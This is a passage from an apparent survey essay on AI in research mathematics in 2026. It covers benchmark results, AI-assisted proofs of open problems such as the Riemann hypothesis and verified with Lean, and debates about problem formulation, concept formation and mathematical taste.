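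The last row of the table also depends on how many systems took part, since each additional system gives every problem another chance of being solved. Ten problems is a small sample for judging any one system. OpenAI's model went from five correct solutions in June to seven in October. A system with an even chance on each problem would solve seven or more of ten about 17% of the time, so the scores alone are modest evidence of improvement. The fall in cost from $117 to $36, on problems with longer human proofs, makes the improvement more convincing.

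### FrontierMath and marking by final answer

A test can be much larger if a computer marks it. FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, contains several hundred unpublished problems that take specialists hours or days. Every answer is a whole number or a formula, so a program can check it instantly. Epoch AI sorts the problems into four tiers, and Tier 4 is the hardest.

The price is that nobody checks the reasoning. A system may spot a pattern in small cases, or compute a value numerically and recognise it, without being able to prove anything. Suppose it properly solves a share *s* of the problems and reaches the right answer by such shortcuts on a share *g* of the rest. Its score is then

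*s* + (1 − *s*)*g*.

With *s* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.2, the score is 44%, and nearly a third of the correct answers have no proof. At the 2024 olympiad, for example, AlphaProof had the right answer to the snail problem but could not prove it.

Automatic marking also limits the kinds of questions a test can include. Most of First Proof's questions call for a proof or a construction and have no single short answer. Abouzaid and colleagues point out that the format that makes problems easy to mark also makes them easy to train on. They add that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to some of its problems and solutions. Keeping those out of training therefore depends on the company's conduct, whereas First Proof's problems were new to everyone.

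Surge AI's RIEMANN-BENCH has the same strengths and weaknesses. Its single-attempt scores from early 2026 were all 6% or lower, but they are probably out of date, given how well Astra did in October.

Scores on research questions can also change a lot with the number of attempts. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) presents 100 research-level questions with known answers, compiled by 49 mathematicians that spring. After five models had tried each question once, 41 remained unsolved. Twenty runs with each of three of those models reduced the number to 16, and three runs with two models that reason for longer reduced it to 2. A question counts as solved if any run solved it, so someone who asks once and doesn't know the answer would do considerably worse.

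### The same model on open problems

Epoch AI has also built a test from problems with no known solution. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose them from 652 for their interest and difficulty. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, on its own, with a budget of $300 per problem. Lean checks the proofs in place of referees, and because the list is fixed, the results include failures as well as successes.

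GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. Yet Astra solved seven of the ten problems in First Proof's third batch, where its attempts cost less than $4 each on average. Some of the gap comes from having to write the proofs in Lean, and some from Bloom's preference for difficult problems. The tests also differ in a way that affects any solver, because somebody had already found a proof of at most 12 pages for each First Proof problem, while an Erdős problem may not have a short proof.

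### What the problems give away

First Proof's problems are research problems with some of the difficulty removed. They are precisely worded, and specialists have checked the solutions. The page limit guarantees that a fairly short proof exists, much as the time limit does at an olympiad.

The research problems reveal less than an olympiad problem does in one respect, since only four of the ten in the second batch stated outright what to prove. The others asked whether a statement was true, in which cases it held, or what formula would work. This misled Momus, which tried to prove false statements in two of its submissions.

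Most of the problems in the first batch were lemmas from larger works, and Abouzaid and colleagues thought that the main results of those works were beyond the systems of the time. They also stress that identifying a lemma as the crucial step takes a lot of effort. A system that is given the lemma to prove does not have to identify it, choose the research question or invent any new concepts needed. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *From Solvers to Research* against inferring general research ability from accepted proofs on a benchmark.

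Even so, mathematicians spend much of their working time proving lemmas. A system that proves nine out of ten, in fields as different as topology and statistics, has an ability that no olympiad exam tests.

### Are the olympiad winners also the best here?

The sharpest comparison comes from Kimi K3, which earned full marks on the 2026 IMO with the harness from *Humanize Olympiad Agents*. In First Proof's third batch, a harness called Humanize used the same model at a cost of about $2,000, and all its submissions contained major errors. The two versions of the harness may differ, but the contrast is too large for that alone to explain. Referees found the system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, OpenAI's leading model from the previous December.

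The other results support the same conclusion. Claude Opus 5 earned a perfect olympiad score without a harness, and its successor, Opus 5.5, solved three problems in Siege and left some unanswered. GPT-5.6 also earned a perfect score, and the later GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems. So models with indistinguishable olympiad scores, or their direct successors, solved between zero and seven research problems, and up to nine with a good harness.

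A perfect olympiad score is clearly not enough for success on these research problems, but it may be close to necessary, since the systems that did best on them come from developers whose models had already reached the top olympiad score. Models with perfect scores can still differ in ability, so a fair test of the link between olympiad and research performance would need olympiad-style problems hard enough to separate the leading models.

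First Proof may also soon be too easy to measure further progress, since ProofCouncil was one problem short of a perfect score. The next batch of problems, due in January 2027, will test open-weight systems separately from the leading commercial ones to find out how they fail.

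## Open problems that AI has solved

Unlike First Proof's questions, open problems have no known answer. During 2026, AI systems went from solving neglected open problems to solving some of the most famous in mathematics.

| Announced in 2026 | Problem | Open since | Check on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Unit distances in the plane | 1946 | Nine mathematicians |
| July | Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions | 1939 | Isabelle, a proof checker |
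| 8 September | Navier–Stokes blow-up with an outside force | 2000, as a prize problem | Lean |
| 26 October | Local smoothing conjecture | 1991 | Lean |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | Lean and several independent checkers |
| 24 November | Polynomial Hirsch conjecture | 1957, in its original form | Lean |

### Erdős problems and Google's Aletheia

The first open problems that AI solved were ones that mathematicians generally regarded as relatively easy. Liu recounts that in January OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proved several of the problems Paul Erdős left behind, and that Harmonic's Aristotle formalized the proofs in Lean.

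One of them, number 397, had been solved before. Write *B*(*n*) for the number of ways to choose *n* things out of 2*n*, so that *B*(1), *B*(2) and *B*(3) are 2, 6 and 20. The problem asks whether products of different numbers of this kind can be equal in only finitely many ways. They can be equal in infinitely many. For any whole number *a* ≥ 2, put *c* = 8*a*² + 8*a* + 1. Then

*B*(*a*) · *B*(2*a* + 2) · *B*(*c*) = *B*(*a* + 1) · *B*(2*a*) · *B*(*c* + 1).

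With *a* = 2 this becomes 6 × 924 × *B*(49) = 20 × 70 × *B*(50), which holds because *B*(50) is exactly 3.96 times *B*(49). The problem was the third on the first day of China's 2012 selection test for its olympiad team. It was on a list of open research problems because the people who kept the list didn't know about the test. Other problems on the list, such as number 728, really were open but were solved with known methods.

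In February, Google DeepMind presented Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini Deep Think that writes proofs in prose, checks them and revises them. It produced a paper in arithmetic geometry without human intervention and contributed to several others written with mathematicians. It also solved four open Erdős problems on its own, in a study of 700.

### Unit distances and the Jacobian conjecture

The first well-known conjecture that AI resolved concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing has almost 2*n* such pairs, and a grid with carefully chosen spacing has somewhat more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed *ε* > 0, the number of pairs stays below *n*<sup>1+*ε*</sup> once *n* is large enough.

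An internal OpenAI model disproved this with arrangements built from number fields, which extend the fractions by adding solutions of polynomial equations. Nine mathematicians then verified and explained the argument. Liu reports that many mathematicians consider the argument worthy of a top journal because its method is so new. This novelty makes it much better evidence of research ability than the January results. Days later, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof.

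The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps given by polynomials, such as

(*x*, *y*) → (*x* + *y*², *y*).

The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much the map stretches areas or volumes near each point. Here the determinant is 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map, (*x*, *y*) → (*x* − *y*², *y*), undoes the first. The conjecture was that a polynomial inverse exists whenever the determinant is a nonzero constant.

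In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5. It is a polynomial map of degree 7 whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, but it has no inverse because it sends different points to the same output. Anyone can check this by calculating the determinant and comparing the outputs at two such points. The counterexample shows that the conjecture is false in every dimension from three up. Experts care most about the two-dimensional case, which is still open, so the result was less important to them than its fame suggests.

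In August, Alpöge and two others, again assisted by Claude, found another easily checked object, a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a 668 × 668 array of 1s and −1s in which any two different rows agree in exactly half their positions. Since 2005, 668 had been the smallest order for which nobody knew whether such a matrix existed.

### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how water and other fluids flow. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning that it develops infinite speeds or similar breakdowns after a finite time. In September, OpenAI released a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A large swarm of agents produced the proof, with about 230,000 lines of Lean. Awan (2026) reports in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* that they took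 88 hours.

Those 88 hours don't include the earlier human research. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to construct blow-ups by repeatedly adding small, fast-varying waves to a flow. The slower motion amplifies these waves until they dominate the flow. The two mathematicians could not make the outside force completely smooth (Tao, 2026). Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University achieved a completely smooth force for several related equations, with significant help from AI.

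Alpöge and Buckmaster had worked towards the Navier–Stokes problem for a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. According to *anaguma's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, Buckmaster was concerned that OpenAI's model might have trained on, or had access to, the drafts they had put into Codex, and he asked OpenAI whether it had. In August, when OpenAI released results on ten open problems, some researchers had similarly suspected that key ideas came from their own unpublished work. Although an open problem has no published solution, unfinished ideas for solving it can still leak into the training data.

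People also disagree about what OpenAI's theorem settles. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) counts it as a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Liu doesn't, because of the outside force. OpenAI also published a written proof alongside the Lean one, and *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that three researchers showed the two don't correspond, so the Lean check guarantees the formal theorem but not the written argument.

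On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof of blow-up without an outside force, also produced with heavy use of AI. It came with about 600,000 lines of Lean. When Liu wrote later that month, nobody had checked the proof independently, and Buckmaster and Alpöge had not yet released its numerical part.

### OpenAI's October release

In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts at once, which Liu groups into 372 families of results. An internal model produced them after attempting about 4,000 problems. Torres, summarising a report in Quanta Magazine, says that most came from a single prompt each. People therefore seem to have contributed little to most of these results beyond the problem and the earlier literature.

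About half the manuscripts were unverified when they appeared. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Liu's checking agent later found mistakes in all eleven preprints it examined, a small share of the total. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) complains that the papers fail to credit earlier ideas and split the results into far too many documents. At this scale, a proof written by a capable model still needs to be checked before the problem counts as solved.

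Later that month, OpenAI settled a more famous question, the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents the proof, which the company's models found on 18 October and formalized in Lean the next day. The result implies two other central conjectures in every dimension, including the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case of Kakeya only in 2025.

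### What the Riemann hypothesis says

The Riemann hypothesis is usually stated in terms of the points where the zeta function equals zero, but an equivalent version concerns prime numbers directly. In this version, every power of a prime *p* has the weight log *p*, using natural logarithms, and every other number has the weight 0. The total weight of the numbers up to *x* is called *ψ*(*x*), and it stays close to *x*. For example, *ψ*(10) is about 7.83 and *ψ*(100) is about 94.05. The hypothesis is that the difference between *ψ*(*x*) and *x* grows no faster than √*x*, apart from logarithmic factors.

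Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had long believed the hypothesis was true and had proved hundreds of theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…". Few expected a proof soon. Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050.

The new proof adapts a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a related but much easier problem. Stepanov worked in finite fields, where arithmetic wraps around as it does on a clock. Take a field with *q* elements, where *q* is odd, and a suitable polynomial *f*. For how many *x* is *f*(*x*) a perfect square? The answer should be about *q*/2, and the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis says that the error is at most a constant times √*q*. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

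1. Construct a polynomial *P*, not zero everywhere, that has a zero of multiplicity *m* at each of the *N* values of *x* to be counted. For example, (*x* − 1)³ has a zero of multiplicity 3 at 1.
2. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counted with multiplicity. So *mN* ≤ *D*, and *N* ≤ *D*/*m*.
3. Keep the degree of *P* below *m*(*q*/2 + *C*√*q*), where *C* is a constant. Then *N* is less than *q*/2 + *C*√*q*.
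4. Do the same for the values of *x* at which *f*(*x*) is not a square. There can't be too many of those either, so *N* can't be much less than *q*/2.

Higher multiplicity gives a tighter bound. If a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a zero of multiplicity 10 at every point to be counted, there are at most 100 such points. At a zero of multiplicity 10, the polynomial and its first nine derivatives are all zero. The main obstacle to using the method on ordinary primes was that there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

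### Alpöge and Claude, 6 October to 16 November

Anthropic had already asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis in the summer. Claude failed but produced a new result about the zeta function. Two Anthropic mathematicians, including Alpöge, examined the result before Anthropic published it in August. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said at the time that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

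*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of Alpöge's account of what happened next. Its timeline begins on 6 October with a determinant in Stepanov's style, which Mowshowitz takes to be an OpenAI announcement. Alpöge says he recognised one of OpenAI's results as Stepanov's argument without the multiplicity. By 20 October he and Claude had settled on the weighted sum over primes. The timeline ends on 16 November with the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a similar claim about a larger family of functions.

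According to Alpöge, he had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided the project to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then proposed a substitute for multiplicity, a long chain of *theta lifts*. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries, and each link imitates one order of multiplicity. For a sum over primes up to *X*, Claude suggested about √*X* links, or about a thousand for primes up to a million. Alpöge singled out this suggestion as the one that would astonish other mathematicians.

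Alpöge writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," and admits that he has little mastery of some of the theory the proof uses. He works for the company that makes Claude, which is a reason for caution, but mathematicians don't usually give away credit for a result like this. He is probably right that Claude supplied decisive ideas, but we can't tell from his account how far Claude would have got with a less expert partner, or with none.

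### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof only in Lean. A prose version drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he chose not to publish it. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the Lean archive contains 175,187 files, with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments.

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement from 21 November, answers all four:

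1. *Is the formal statement right?* It is the one in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined carefully.
2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. *Does it prove that statement and not an altered one?* Two independent programs compared the statements and found them identical.
4. *Is the proof valid?* Lean's kernel accepted it, as did several checkers written in other programming languages. Two of these come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

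Using many checkers guards against a bug in any one of them. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes another full check, in which an independent kernel went through all 1,484,729 declarations that the main theorems depend on.

Volunteers also combined the proof with an existing Lean library to derive Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Under this inequality, the divisors of any whole number *n* above 5,040 add up to less than about 1.781 × *n* × log log *n*. For *n* = 10,080, the sum is 39,312 and the limit is about 39,880. The inequality is useful because it is concrete enough for anyone to see what it means without relying on the formal definition of the zeta function.

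On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. It has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original 17 million, and Rubinstein's checks of it finished without errors the next day. Most of the original lines evidently came from how the proof was found and written and were not needed to prove the theorems. The new proof is still very long, and people are only beginning to understand it. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, a working draft, reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright.

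A human attempt at the same theorem, an unfinished 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI, appeared within hours of Alpöge's. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated the draft into Lean and found that 293 statements were false as printed and that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Experts had been reading the draft for months, so the episode also shows how much AI has sped up the checking of long proofs.

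### Two results in optimization

On 24 November, OpenAI released solutions to what Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). Both concern linear programming, which means finding the best value of a quantity, such as profit, under linear constraints. The constraints define a many-dimensional shape with flat faces, and a best value, if there is one, can usually be found at a corner.

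Researchers already had efficient algorithms for linear programming, but these need more arithmetic steps when the numbers in the problem have more digits. OpenAI's new algorithm is *strongly polynomial*, so the number of steps depends only on how many variables and constraints the problem has.

In the other result, OpenAI's models disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and the proof was checked in Lean. The conjecture held that, in every dimension, any two corners of a flat-sided convex shape are connected by a path along its edges whose length is bounded by a fixed power of the number of faces. On a cube, for example, which has six faces, any corner is at most three edges from any other. The simplex method, a classic algorithm, solves linear programs by moving along edges from corner to corner. On some shapes, therefore, no version of it can always be fast, and a strongly polynomial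 algorithm for linear programming would have to work differently.

### What a list of successes leaves out

All these cases come from announcements, and developers seldom announce failures. Google's study of Erdős problems is unusually helpful because it also reports failures. In that study, Aletheia tried 700 problems that Thomas Bloom's website listed as open and discarded most of its attempts. Experts then graded 200 of the answers it kept.

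| Google's Erdős study | Number |
|---|---|
| Open problems tried | 700 |
| Answers that experts graded | 200 |
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but only for a reading of the problem that nobody intended | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |
| Open problems Aletheia solved on its own | 4 |

Aletheia solved four open Erdős problems, or 0.6% of those it tried. About one in fifteen of the answers it kept was right, and several of the thirteen good answers repeated published solutions. Later systems are better, but AlphaProof Nexus and GPT-6 Astra each solved under 3% of the Erdős problems they tried.

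Even a very unreliable system will produce a result to announce if it attempts enough problems. A system that solves one open problem in a thousand has an even chance of at least one success in 700 attempts, and a 98% chance in 4,000, the number in OpenAI's October project. Outsiders can tell that OpenAI did much better than one in a thousand because it disclosed roughly how many problems it tried. However, dividing 372 by 4,000 doesn't give a success rate, because a family of results may cover several problems and some of the manuscripts were wrong.

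Selection is less of a worry with the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it as a test in advance rather than picking it from a long list afterward. But we know about the failed attempt in the summer mainly because it produced something worth publishing. Someone with another hard problem can't tell from Alpöge's success how likely Claude is to solve it, or how many months of expert guidance and how much computing it would take.

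These omissions affect estimates of reliability and cost but not the validity of the theorems, because earlier failed attempts don't make a proof that Lean accepts any less correct.

### How much of the sceptics' argument survives

Specialised theory is no longer a barrier to AI in general. The sceptics had named it as one of three things that research needs and olympiad problems don't test, along with sustained work and judgement about what to ask. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The unit-distance result used deep theory from one field to settle a question in another, so it is also hard to dismiss as a contest trick.

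The evidence on sustained work is more mixed. A proof with 819,000 theorems and lemmas shows that systems can get past the limits of a single context, one of the obstacles on Daniel Litt's list. But Alpöge did much of the planning for the Riemann proof, at least at the start. OpenAI's single-prompt results show that a system can solve research problems without continuous guidance, though no published case shows one doing so over six weeks on a problem as hard as Riemann's.

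AI systems also remain less reliable on open problems than on olympiad problems. The best systems solve every problem on an olympiad paper but only a few per cent of the open problems on a list. Human mathematicians fail at most open problems too, so this doesn't mean that the systems lack research ability. But a perfect olympiad score is a poor guide to whether a system will solve a particular open problem. Some systems have succeeded at both, which doesn't show that olympiad ability brings research ability with it.

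These cases least challenge the part of the argument about judging which questions to ask, since people had posed every problem in the first table, most of them decades earlier. Within a proof, though, asking and answering are harder to separate. Claude chose to study a chain of theta lifts, which Alpöge had not done, although he had thought about the problem since he was a student.

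## Choosing questions, forming concepts and judging what matters

People had posed all the famous problems that AI solved in 2026. Mathematicians also have to choose questions and state them precisely (problem formulation), and judge which questions, concepts and proofs are worth pursuing (mathematical taste). Évariste Galois's work on equations shows what these skills involve and why contest scores can't measure them.

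### How Galois changed a question about equations

The quadratic formula solves any equation of degree 2 with arithmetic and a square root. Longer formulas of the same kind solve equations of degrees 3 and 4. By 1824 Niels Henrik Abel had shown that no such formula solves every equation of degree 5. Arithmetic and roots are still enough for some of these equations. The fifth root of 2 solves *x*⁵ − 2 = 0, for instance, but no such expression solves *x*⁵ − *x* − 1 = 0. Abel's theorem did not explain what makes the two equations different.

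Galois studied the ways of rearranging an equation's solutions. For example, (*x*² − 2)(*x*² − 3) = 0 has the solutions √2, −√2, √3 and −√3. They can be rearranged in 24 ways, but most of these would make an equation that the solutions satisfy false. For instance, √2 can't replace √3, because its square is 2 rather than 3. Only four rearrangements keep all such equations true: swap √2 with −√2, swap √3 with −√3, do both, or do neither. These four form a *group*, because doing one after another always gives one of the four, and so does undoing any of them.

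Galois showed that arithmetic and taking roots are enough to solve a polynomial equation if and only if its group can be broken down into stages in which the order of operations doesn't matter.

- For *x*⁵ − 2 = 0, number the five complex solutions from 0 to 4 around a circle. The permitted rearrangements send solution *k* to solution *ak* + *b*, counting from 4 back round to 0, where *a* is between 1 and 4 and *b* between 0 and 4. That makes 20. The five rotations (*a* = 1) form one stage and the four choices of *a* the other, so roots are enough.
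- For *x*⁵ − *x* − 1 = 0, all 120 rearrangements are possible. A stage of size 2 comes off, but the order of operations matters in the remaining group of 60, which doesn't come apart any further. Roots are not enough.

An examiner could define groups and ask contestants to prove Galois's theorem, but then the exam paper would contain the step that Galois had to find. If the examiner left the definition out, markers would have to score an unfamiliar concept before anyone knew what it was good for. Galois died in 1832 and his main paper on equations appeared only in 1846, whereas IMO coordinators have to agree on scores within days. A contestant may well invent a useful concept during the exam, but would earn points only for the proof it leads to.

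### Four sources of new mathematics

In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, Gangloff (2026) describes four sources of new mathematics and estimates how much of each is within reach of current language models. Galois's groups are one of the main examples.

| Source | Example | Within reach | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
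| Formalizing something people already do | Turing's abstract machine, modelled on a clerk following rules | Judging a proposed formalization by what follows from it | Noticing that the practice is worth formalizing |
| Borrowing from science | Kolmogorov and Sinai's use of entropy, from physics, to tell abstract systems apart | Little at present | Possibly everything, until models can experiment in simulated worlds |
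| Solving a problem | Galois's groups | Finding an example or counterexample | A theory that reorganizes the subject |
| Connecting distant fields | A link between the algebra and the geometry of knots | Spotting a correlation between known quantities | Building a connection where none exists |

In the 2021 knot example, a machine-learning model found the correlation and a mathematician worked out the theorem that explains it. Gangloff thinks strength in one row probably doesn't carry over to the others, and so wants benchmarks to report separate scores.

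Some conjectures come from a pattern. The Collatz conjecture, for example, is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Others attract attention because they would imply another result, as the conjecture about elliptic curves implied Fermat's Last Theorem. A model can work backwards from a goal to a useful lemma, but Gangloff doubts that it could have thought of Frey's curve.

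Gangloff builds on an argument by the AI researcher Tom Zahavy, who uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of inference into three kinds. Deduction is reasoning from the rule that all the beans in a bag are white to the conclusion that a bean from the bag will be white. Induction is inferring that rule after seeing many white beans come out. Abduction is using the rule to guess that some white beans on a table came from the bag. Zahavy argues that language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but lack the abductive jump that produces new axioms. His example is general relativity, whose starting principles Einstein reached by imagining physical situations, with little relevant data and no theory from which to deduce them. Gangloff accepts that language models lack something, but thinks that in mathematics they lack several different abilities.

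### Do models only recombine what they know?

The pessimistic part of Gangloff's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Current models recombine and search through moves they have learned.
2. Such a search finds only objects of a kind that someone has already specified.
3. Some advances, such as Galois's, require a new kind of object.
4. So current models can't make those advances, however long they search.

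Gangloff infers the first premise from the observation that nearly all the headline results of AI systems were examples or counterexamples when the systems had chosen for themselves what to search for. One objection is that more computing or better training could remove the limit, but Gangloff replies that this only makes the search of a given space more thorough. Another is that a system could propose definitions and keep those that lead to many theorems. Gangloff agrees that this would help judge definitions, but thinks someone must first decide what kind of thing to define. Models have been trained on an immense amount of text about how mathematicians work, but Gangloff doubts that this is enough for them to identify which practices deserve a theory. He calls all this a bet, which he would lose if a system proposed a new category of object that later proved fruitful.

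The argument is weakest in its distinction between new objects and new combinations of existing ones. Joseph-Louis Lagrange used rearrangements of solutions to study equations decades before Galois, so groups were partly a new combination too. Gangloff concedes that every definition uses existing pieces, and suggests that a new concept is usually short and that later work reuses it. By that standard, recombination could produce a concept as important as groups, and whether models can find such combinations is an empirical question.

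Some results since Gangloff's August 2026 paper fit the pattern. The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is a counterexample, and the Navier–Stokes blow-up is a construction. But the local smoothing conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis are general statements, so AI is no longer limited to finding examples, at least when people choose the problem.

The Riemann proof also tests the claim about connecting fields. Much of the original analogy came from Alpöge, but Claude's chain of theta lifts is close to a new connection. Theta lifts were already known, and it is too early to tell whether anyone will reuse the chain.

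An earlier result is harder to explain as the product of a long search. Physics World describes an Erdős problem that mathematicians had worked on for 60 years, starting from Erdős's own framing in terms of probability. A language model took a different approach and found a proof less than a page long. This is good evidence that models can find an unfamiliar approach to an existing question, but it isn't good evidence that they can come up with such questions themselves.

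### Can AI propose good questions or recognise them?

A program can generate endless true or plausible statements, so the hard part is finding ones worth proving. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) reports that conjectures from one earlier system often reduced immediately to known problems. Experts judged how significant the knot project's conjectures were, but they used no scoring method that others could repeat.

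Newer projects use AI judges instead. In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026), agents start from a published paper and propose a conjecture. An AI referee with a budget of $3.50 then tries to reject it as false, already known, easy or a routine variation. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) describes a system that searches for candidate conjectures, criticises them and translates them into Lean. Its experiments test the candidates for "high problem taste" but not for truth. Both designs are useful only if the AI judges' opinions resemble those of mathematicians.

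In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people with college mathematics experience and 12 language models to rate contest problems from a set of 18 for interest and difficulty. The models' average ratings accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. Two halves of the human group agreed at about 72%, so the best models did as well as anyone could expect. But the reasoning models' interest ratings closely followed their difficulty ratings, with over 90% of the variation in common, compared with 47% for a typical person.

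Mishra and colleagues also had three models write 90 contest problems and removed the invalid ones by hand. Another 30 people rated the rest for interest, and each model's problems averaged about 60 out of 100. None of the models tested could reliably predict which of these problems people would like. The best correlation was 0.34, which could be due to chance in a sample this size. A system that wrote its own problems would therefore have had trouble picking the interesting ones. These models are now old, and an interesting contest problem is much smaller in scope than an interesting research question.

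Research mathematics has a record of what people valued. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) checked which Mathlib theorems contributors had marked as the main results of a file, put on lists of notable theorems, or given a name. Gangloff then used a simple formula to predict these choices from measurements of each theorem and its proof, such as their length and the number of fields the proof draws on. The table shows how often each method ranked a chosen theorem above an unchosen one. Guessing would give 50%.

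| People's choice | Formula | AI judge, statement only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result of a file | 78% | 76% | 81% |
| On a list of notable theorems | 83% | 81% | 87% |
| Has a name | 83% | 77% | 84% |

When the AI judge could also read the proof, it did about as well as the formula on the first and third rows and better on the second. Different groups also valued similar things. With one set of weights for all three rows, the formula's score for main results fell only from 0.783 to 0.758. Since 0.5 is chance, it kept

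(0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5) ≈ 91%

of its predictive power, and 98% or more for the other two rows.

Even a formula, or the modest open model from 2024 that served as the judge, can therefore predict some of what mathematicians call taste. However, Mathlib contains only theorems that people thought worth writing down, so the test leaves out the much larger number of statements that nobody recorded. The formula also gives higher scores to theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements, so it might undervalue good definitions. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes what he considers his second-best theorem as "shockingly easy to prove" once he had the preliminaries right.

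No comparable experiment exists for definitions. Galois's definition took decades to prove its worth, and an experiment can't easily wait that long.

### Euclid's propositions proved again

Writing a proof also involves taste, because the writer chooses which earlier results to rely on. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, asked three models to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. For each proposition, the model received only the statement and the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions it could cite. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the full set three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each.

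Li and colleagues measured the similarity of two proofs by dividing the number of sources both cite by the number at least one cites. If one proof cites *A*, *B* and *C* and another cites *B*, *C*, *D* and *E*, their similarity is 2/5. The three Opus runs averaged 0.68 with each other but only 0.37 with the proofs in the standard English translation of Euclid. About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% in the translation. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established theorems made almost no difference.

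Euclid proves one proposition about ratios by contradiction, using three earlier theorems. The AI proof instead checks the definition of equal ratios directly, so the two proofs have no citations in common.

Some of the difference is probably only in how the proofs cite their steps. About 68% of Opus's proofs follow Euclid's path but cite at a different level of detail, often naming axioms that Euclid leaves unstated. Only about 27% take a different route. The figure of 0.68 also compares a model with itself, though the other models' proofs were generally closer to Opus's than to Euclid's too. The preference for basic facts could help to explain why people find AI proofs hard to read. A theorem that many later proofs cite saves readers from repeating its argument, and the models relied less on such theorems. This is a difference in style, since the checks detected no errors in the two newer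 models' proofs.

### From a first proof to standard theory

Tao's essay explains why such differences matter. Tao starts with the goal of solving as many problems as possible and keeps finding that it leaves something out, until he has five stages:

1. *Proof generation*: someone finds an argument.
2. *Verification*: people or programs check it.
3. *Exposition*: someone explains it clearly.
4. *Publication and acceptance*: other mathematicians digest the result and use it.
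5. *Canonicalization*: the result enters the standard theory, in its natural generality and with its best proof.

AI has greatly accelerated the first two stages. Its record on the third is mixed, as First Proof's referees also found. Tao adds that an explanation can be too smooth. Readers of a human proof can tell that a step is hard from an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and polishing can remove these signs. He expects the last stage to be the hardest for AI to speed up because it needs broad agreement among mathematicians.

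The five stages rest on Thurston's view that the aim of mathematics is for people to understand it better. Li and colleagues recount that in September 2026 twenty-five Fields Medallists signed an open letter making a similar point, which called problem-solving only a "tool and proxy" for understanding. Problem-solving used to be a good proxy because finding a hard proof nearly always required understanding it. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) describes how AI is separating finding a proof from understanding it. A good proof shows readers which steps matter most, so they can judge whether the method will work elsewhere, but a list of valid steps may not show this.

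### Does a proof have to be intelligible?

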